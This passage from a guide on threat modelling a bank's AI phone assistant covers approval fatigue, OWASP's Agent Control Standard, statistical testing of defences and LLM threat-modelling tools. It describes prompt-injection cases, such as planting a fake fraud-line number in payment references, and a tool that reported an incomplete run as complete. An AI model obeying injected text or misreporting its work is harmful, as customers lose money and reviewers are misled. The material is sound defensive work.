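The payee check appears in two of the three columns, so it is probably the first thing to build. Looking for controls that address several threats also helps in prioritising a long list of recommendations. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, report that their scanning tool made 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent. Encrypting the agent's data and properly managing its passwords and keys addressed nearly half of the threats the tool found. These figures come from the tool's developers, and the number of threats a control addresses doesn't show how much harm it prevents.

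A shared control can also fail against several threats at once. If a programming error lets the assistant add payees, the bank loses its main protection against both the note and the cloned voice. The team should therefore write in both columns that the two defences depend on the same check.

Controls can create new threats. The logs that let the bank investigate a hostile note also hold customers' balances and private circumstances, and an engineer fixing a slow call may be able to read them all. Ma and Schmid list logs among the places where an agent can leak data, along with its memory and its messages to other agents.

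The bank can log a reference number instead of each balance or note, and keep the content in a separate store that only investigators can open. It should set a deletion date and record who looks at what. The logs need their own row in the register, with a threat such as "An employee with access to the logs looks up a neighbour's debts."

### When people approve too much

A bank can end up requiring human approval too often because it seems like an easy control for almost any threat. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Meta gives the example of a user who confirms a warning without reading it. Neither measured how quickly this happens, but the number of approvals the bank would need is a reason for concern.

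If 1,000 callers a day request a transfer and a clerk spends two minutes reviewing each request, the reviews take 33 hours a day. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, a clerk who reviews 200 a day sees a fraudulent one about once a week and approves nearly everything else. She will probably start approving requests from habit. If the bank sent her only the 30 strangest requests each day, she would need an hour to review them and would have a reason to look at each one.

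The bank also has to ask the right person to approve a payment. A clerk can see that an account has received money from forty strangers this week, but she doesn't know who the customer's sister is. The customer knows, but she can get tired of approvals too. If the app asks her about every £5 payment, she may tap "yes" on a £5,000 one. This is another reason for the £250 limit, even though it leaves some risk.

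The approval screen should show the payee, the amount and anything unusual, all taken from the request itself, because a summary by the model could repeat the false story that led to the request. If nobody responds, the program should cancel the transfer. Card blocks should still go ahead without approval, because the bank can undo them.

### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

The bank can put these checks in its own program. A firm that buys agents from several suppliers has a harder job, because each product may offer different places to attach a check, or none. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to make those places uniform. According to Fogel's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (2026), version 0.1.0 came out on 27 May 2026, and the standard's contributors have since donated it to OWASP.

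OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines hooks, which are points in an agent's run where outside software can inspect what is about to happen and apply a rule. Its stated aim is to let a firm write rules once and use them with different agent products. BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* lists three layers: Instrument for enforcing rules, Trace for recording what agents do, and Inspect for keeping an inventory of agents. Microsoft has published a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so a buyer should check which one a supplier means.

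A hook gives the firm somewhere to put a rule, but the firm still has to write a good one. If the rule at the bank's transfer hook allowed any payee mentioned in the customer notes, the fraudster's letter would still work. The standard is also very new, and Fogel's company, Pillar Security, helped found it, so his account isn't independent evidence that it works. The bank has one assistant and three tools of its own, so it can wait to adopt the standard. The standard would be more useful if the bank bought an agent from another company and needed to apply the same payee check there.

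## Testing the controls and keeping the threat model current

Every threat in the bank's register now has a control and a test, but a control can pass its test while the threat model is wrong somewhere else. A payee check that never fails doesn't help if a developer has since added a second transfer tool that is missing from the drawing. To answer Shostack's fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", the team needs to check separately whether the drawing matches the running system, whether the list of threats is complete enough, and whether the controls work.

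### Checking the drawing

The team can follow a few real calls through the logs. Every program, data store and outside company that handles part of a call should appear in the drawing. The team can then list every account that has permission to change the ledger. If nobody recognises one of those accounts, the drawing is missing an arrow. Finally, someone can print a complete context window and trace each passage to its source. Someone who didn't make the drawing should do these checks, because the person who left something out is likely to overlook it again.

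### Checking the list of threats

Nobody has a full list of the threats to the bank's assistant, so the team can't directly measure how complete its own list is. But it can test its method on a system whose weaknesses are known. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used two deliberately insecure applications. One, VulnBank, is a practice bank with an AI customer support assistant and 63 known vulnerabilities.

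The researchers gave Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which is based on STRIDE, diagrams and descriptions of the applications but not their vulnerabilities. An expert then counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one of the threats the tool listed described it or the condition that made it exploitable. The tool covered 35 of VulnBank's 63 vulnerabilities and missed all ten in the AI assistant. The bank's team could also try its own method on VulnBank. A poor result would be a clear warning, but a good one would be little evidence about how the method performs on the telephone line, because VulnBank is a web application.

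The team can also estimate how many threats it has missed by having two people list threats separately. Suppose one finds 20 threats, the other finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's threats, so she may have found about half of all threats, which suggests a total of 50. Together they have found 35, so they have missed about 15. The number missed is probably higher, because both people tend to find the obvious threats, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

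### Turning a threat into a test

Before running a test, the team should write down the attacker's goal and access, the number of attempts and the pass mark. Otherwise, it may be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. The table gives two examples. In the second, a stranger uses a payment reference to plant a false telephone number for the bank's fraud department.

| | Payee check | Filter on payment references |
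|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Send money to an account the customer has not saved | Make the assistant tell a customer to ring the attacker's number |
| Attacker's access | Complete control of the model's tool requests | One-penny payments with any reference |
| Attempts | Each kind of unsaved or malformed payee, once | 300 different references, each on a new call |
| Evidence of success | The test ledger | The recorded reply |
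| Pass mark | No money moves | No successes, and correct answers to at least 98 of 100 ordinary questions about payments |

The payee check is ordinary software, so the team can send it requests without going through the model. Sending the same request 300 times would add little, because the program should treat it the same way each time. The second test needs many attempts because the model's replies vary. It also needs the ordinary questions, because a filter that removed every payment reference would block the attack but also stop the assistant from telling customers what a payment was for.

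Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences and found that defences tested only on a fixed set of attacks do worse against attackers who adapt. The bank should therefore also have testers who can hear each reply and revise their next attempt.

### What 300 failed attacks can tell the bank

Suppose all 300 attacks on the filter fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero. When no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives this limit approximately. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks, all of them failures. A single success in the original 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

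A 1% success rate is high for an attacker who can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and 100 one-penny payments cost the attacker £1. To be confident that this chance is below 5%, the bank would need to show that the success rate is about 0.05% or lower, which would take nearly 6,000 test attacks with no successes. This is another reason to protect transfers with a check outside the model.

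These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what a real attacker would do. Suppose the team writes 15 references and tries each one 20 times. If the filter always catches or always misses a particular reference, the 300 attempts provide only 15 independent results, and the true rate could be as high as 18%. Attempts during the same call aren't independent either, because an earlier refusal stays in the context window and can influence the next reply.

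When a tester learns from each reply, their attempts also depend on each other, so the team can count each tester as one attempt. If 20 testers each get an hour and all of them fail, up to about 14% of similar testers might still succeed. Reporting that figure describes the evidence more fairly than reporting "2,000 attacks blocked".

### Testing with realistic sound

Tests of the voice line need to vary the speaker's accent, the background noise, the telephone compression and whether the sound is played through the air. A clean audio file fed straight into the software leaves out most of what affects the sound on a real call. In the call-centre study by Delgado and colleagues, the best detector missed about twice the share of cloned voices when they were played through a loudspeaker.

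Testing every combination of conditions leaves few attempts for each. Five accents, three noise levels, two kinds of phone connection and two ways of delivering the sound make 60 combinations, so 300 attempts allow only five per combination. If all five fail, the attack's true success rate for that combination could still be as high as 45%. A good overall result can therefore hide a serious weakness that an attacker could find and keep using.

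The team could begin with a few attempts at each combination and then spend most of its effort on the ones that gave the worst results. It should use fresh attempts to measure the rate, because a combination can look bad in five attempts by chance. The team should also test genuine callers under the same conditions and report their results separately for each accent, because a customer can't choose another accent to get past the identity check.

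Some useful tests need no attacker. The team can check that no money moves when a television says "yes" during a confirmation, when the line is silent, or when the caller is on speakerphone and the assistant hears itself.

### When to reopen the threat model

OWASP recommends a new threat model after a new feature, a security incident or a change in infrastructure or architecture, according to Wäspi (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*. For the bank, the main events would be:

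| Event | What may no longer be true | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Results of tests that depend on the model | Rerun them before switching |
| New tool | The limit on what a misled model can do | Add the tool to the drawing and check whose credentials it uses |
| New data source | The list of people who can put text in the context window | Find out who can write to it |
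| New language | Results of tests carried out only in English | Repeat the tests in that language |
| New voice feature | Assumptions about what the assistant hears and records | Ask the four questions about sound again |
| Incident | The assumption that failed | Find the row that should have covered it, or ask why there isn't one |

An incident at another bank with a similar assistant should also prompt a review of the threat model. The team also needs a fixed review date, because attackers can improve while the bank's system stays the same.

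The supplier may change the model without telling the bank, so the team could run the same 20 test calls every morning and compare the replies. This could reveal that the assistant has started wording its confirmations differently, although 20 calls are too few to measure a 1% failure rate.

People can easily forget to start a review. A link to the ticket system, which a developer requested in the trial by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, could help by opening one whenever someone at the bank requests a new tool. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) go further and propose that a language model regenerate the threat model whenever a new component appears, for people to review at their next session.

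### Tools that draft threat models

ThreMoLIA combines a language model with a searchable store of threat lists, design documents and earlier threat models. Its first trial was a single exercise with ChatGPT-3.5 on a simple application. In 2026, Adamov and colleagues, who include ThreMoLIA's developers, compared Microsoft's tool with a later version of ThreMoLIA running on GPT-5.

| Application and input | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
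|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, a practice cloud system | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank, basic input | 46 of 63 | 35 of 63 |
| VulnBank, some project documents added | 54 of 63 | Not tested |
| VulnBank, more documents added | 52 of 63 | Not tested |
| VulnBank, last two results combined | 58 of 63 | Not tested |

ThreMoLIA also did better than Microsoft's tool on vulnerabilities outside the AI assistant. Its best configurations covered all ten vulnerabilities in the assistant, so the combined result includes 48 of the other 53, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool. But the researchers ran ThreMoLIA three times in each configuration and Microsoft's tool only once. They also didn't count threats that matched no known vulnerability, so a tool could raise its score by producing a long list. GPT-5's training data may have included the applications, although the researchers changed the applications'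 names. The study did not compare the output with an expert's threat model.

ASTRIDE (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) uses three models that can read images to suggest threats from a diagram of the system, and a fourth model to combine their suggestions. It adds a category for attacks on AI agents to STRIDE. The developers trained the image models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams. Their evaluation consists of training curves and sample outputs. The curves show signs that a model overfitted its training data. In one sample, a model found one threat before training and three afterwards.

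Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification. However, they don't report how many threats it found, missed or falsely reported across their test diagrams, or compare it with experts. Finding three threats instead of one is an improvement only if the threats apply to the system.

*STRIDE GPT*, an open-source tool, drafts threat models from a written description, a diagram or program code. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, Batista (2025) compared its output with her own list of 17 threats to one web application. She tried three language models with four sets of instructions, and used a language model to score their answers from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 1.94 for elevation of privilege to 4.37 for spoofing, and no combination of model and instructions was best for every type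 of threat.

The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also one of the three models tested. It usually gave its own threats the lowest scores, so bias towards its own output doesn't seem to explain the results. A bigger problem is that 90% of each score depended on matching Batista's list, so a real threat she had missed would count against the tool. She also tested an older version of STRIDE GPT with models that are now outdated.

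Larger comparisons had similar results. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, compared 56 threat models from six tools with human work and found that the tools did particularly badly on expert-level threats. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found some plausible threats missing from the reference lists, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work.

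#### Typical failures

The models in Batista's study kept producing generic threats. A threat such as "An attacker compromises an account through social engineering" could describe almost any system. Showing the models examples of generic threats to avoid helped with spoofing, but their tampering threats still lacked detail. The models also put threats in the wrong STRIDE category and sometimes invented details. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight fairly small models on classifying six threats to 5G networks, and some labels contradicted the models' own explanations. Extra training on security or telecommunications text did not consistently help.

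A tool can also ignore trust boundaries that are in the drawing. Wäspi's prototype looks for threats by comparing the description of each component with a list of known threats. It considers the arrows and boundaries only later, when it checks and ranks the threats it has found. The bank's ledger would therefore get the same initial list of threats whether or not strangers could write payment references into it.

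Parts of the system missing from the analysis are harder to notice. The change log for *STRIDE GPT* describes an analysis of a practice application in which the tool left two of six services out of its plan but reported that the run was complete. It had sampled files in alphabetical order and run out of room before reaching the later ones. Version 0.20 fixes this and marks any part it skipped or failed to analyse. Before relying on a report that lists no threats for a component, the team should check that the tool examined that component.

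A second language model reviewing the draft may not find what is missing. *ThreatForest* (2026) warns that a model judging another model's threats can share its blind spots. The paper's own judges gave ratings within one level of those from a judge in a different model family 97.6% of the time, but models that agree can still overlook the same threat.

The bank could still use one of these tools to check its team's list of threats. The team should write that list first, because people who start from a long, fluent draft may stop looking for other threats. The team should also remove confidential details before sending a description to an outside model, since a description of the bank's weak points would help a thief.

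### How an outsider can judge a threat model

Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, suggest that a good description of a threat identifies the design flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the particular system. An outsider can use these points along with a few others to judge the whole threat model:

- **The drawing:** Does it have a date and a model version, and can someone follow a real call through it?
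- **The boundaries:** Does every arrow that crosses a trust boundary have a threat beside it, or a reason why there is none?
- **The threats:** Would they still make sense if someone replaced the bank with a supermarket? If most would, they are too generic.
- **Accidents:** Does the list include harm without an attacker, such as a misheard amount?
- **The controls:** Does each serious threat have an owner and a control that still works if the model is fooled?
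- **The tests:** Do the results give the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the failures?
- **The remaining risk:** Who accepted it, and what would make them look at it again?
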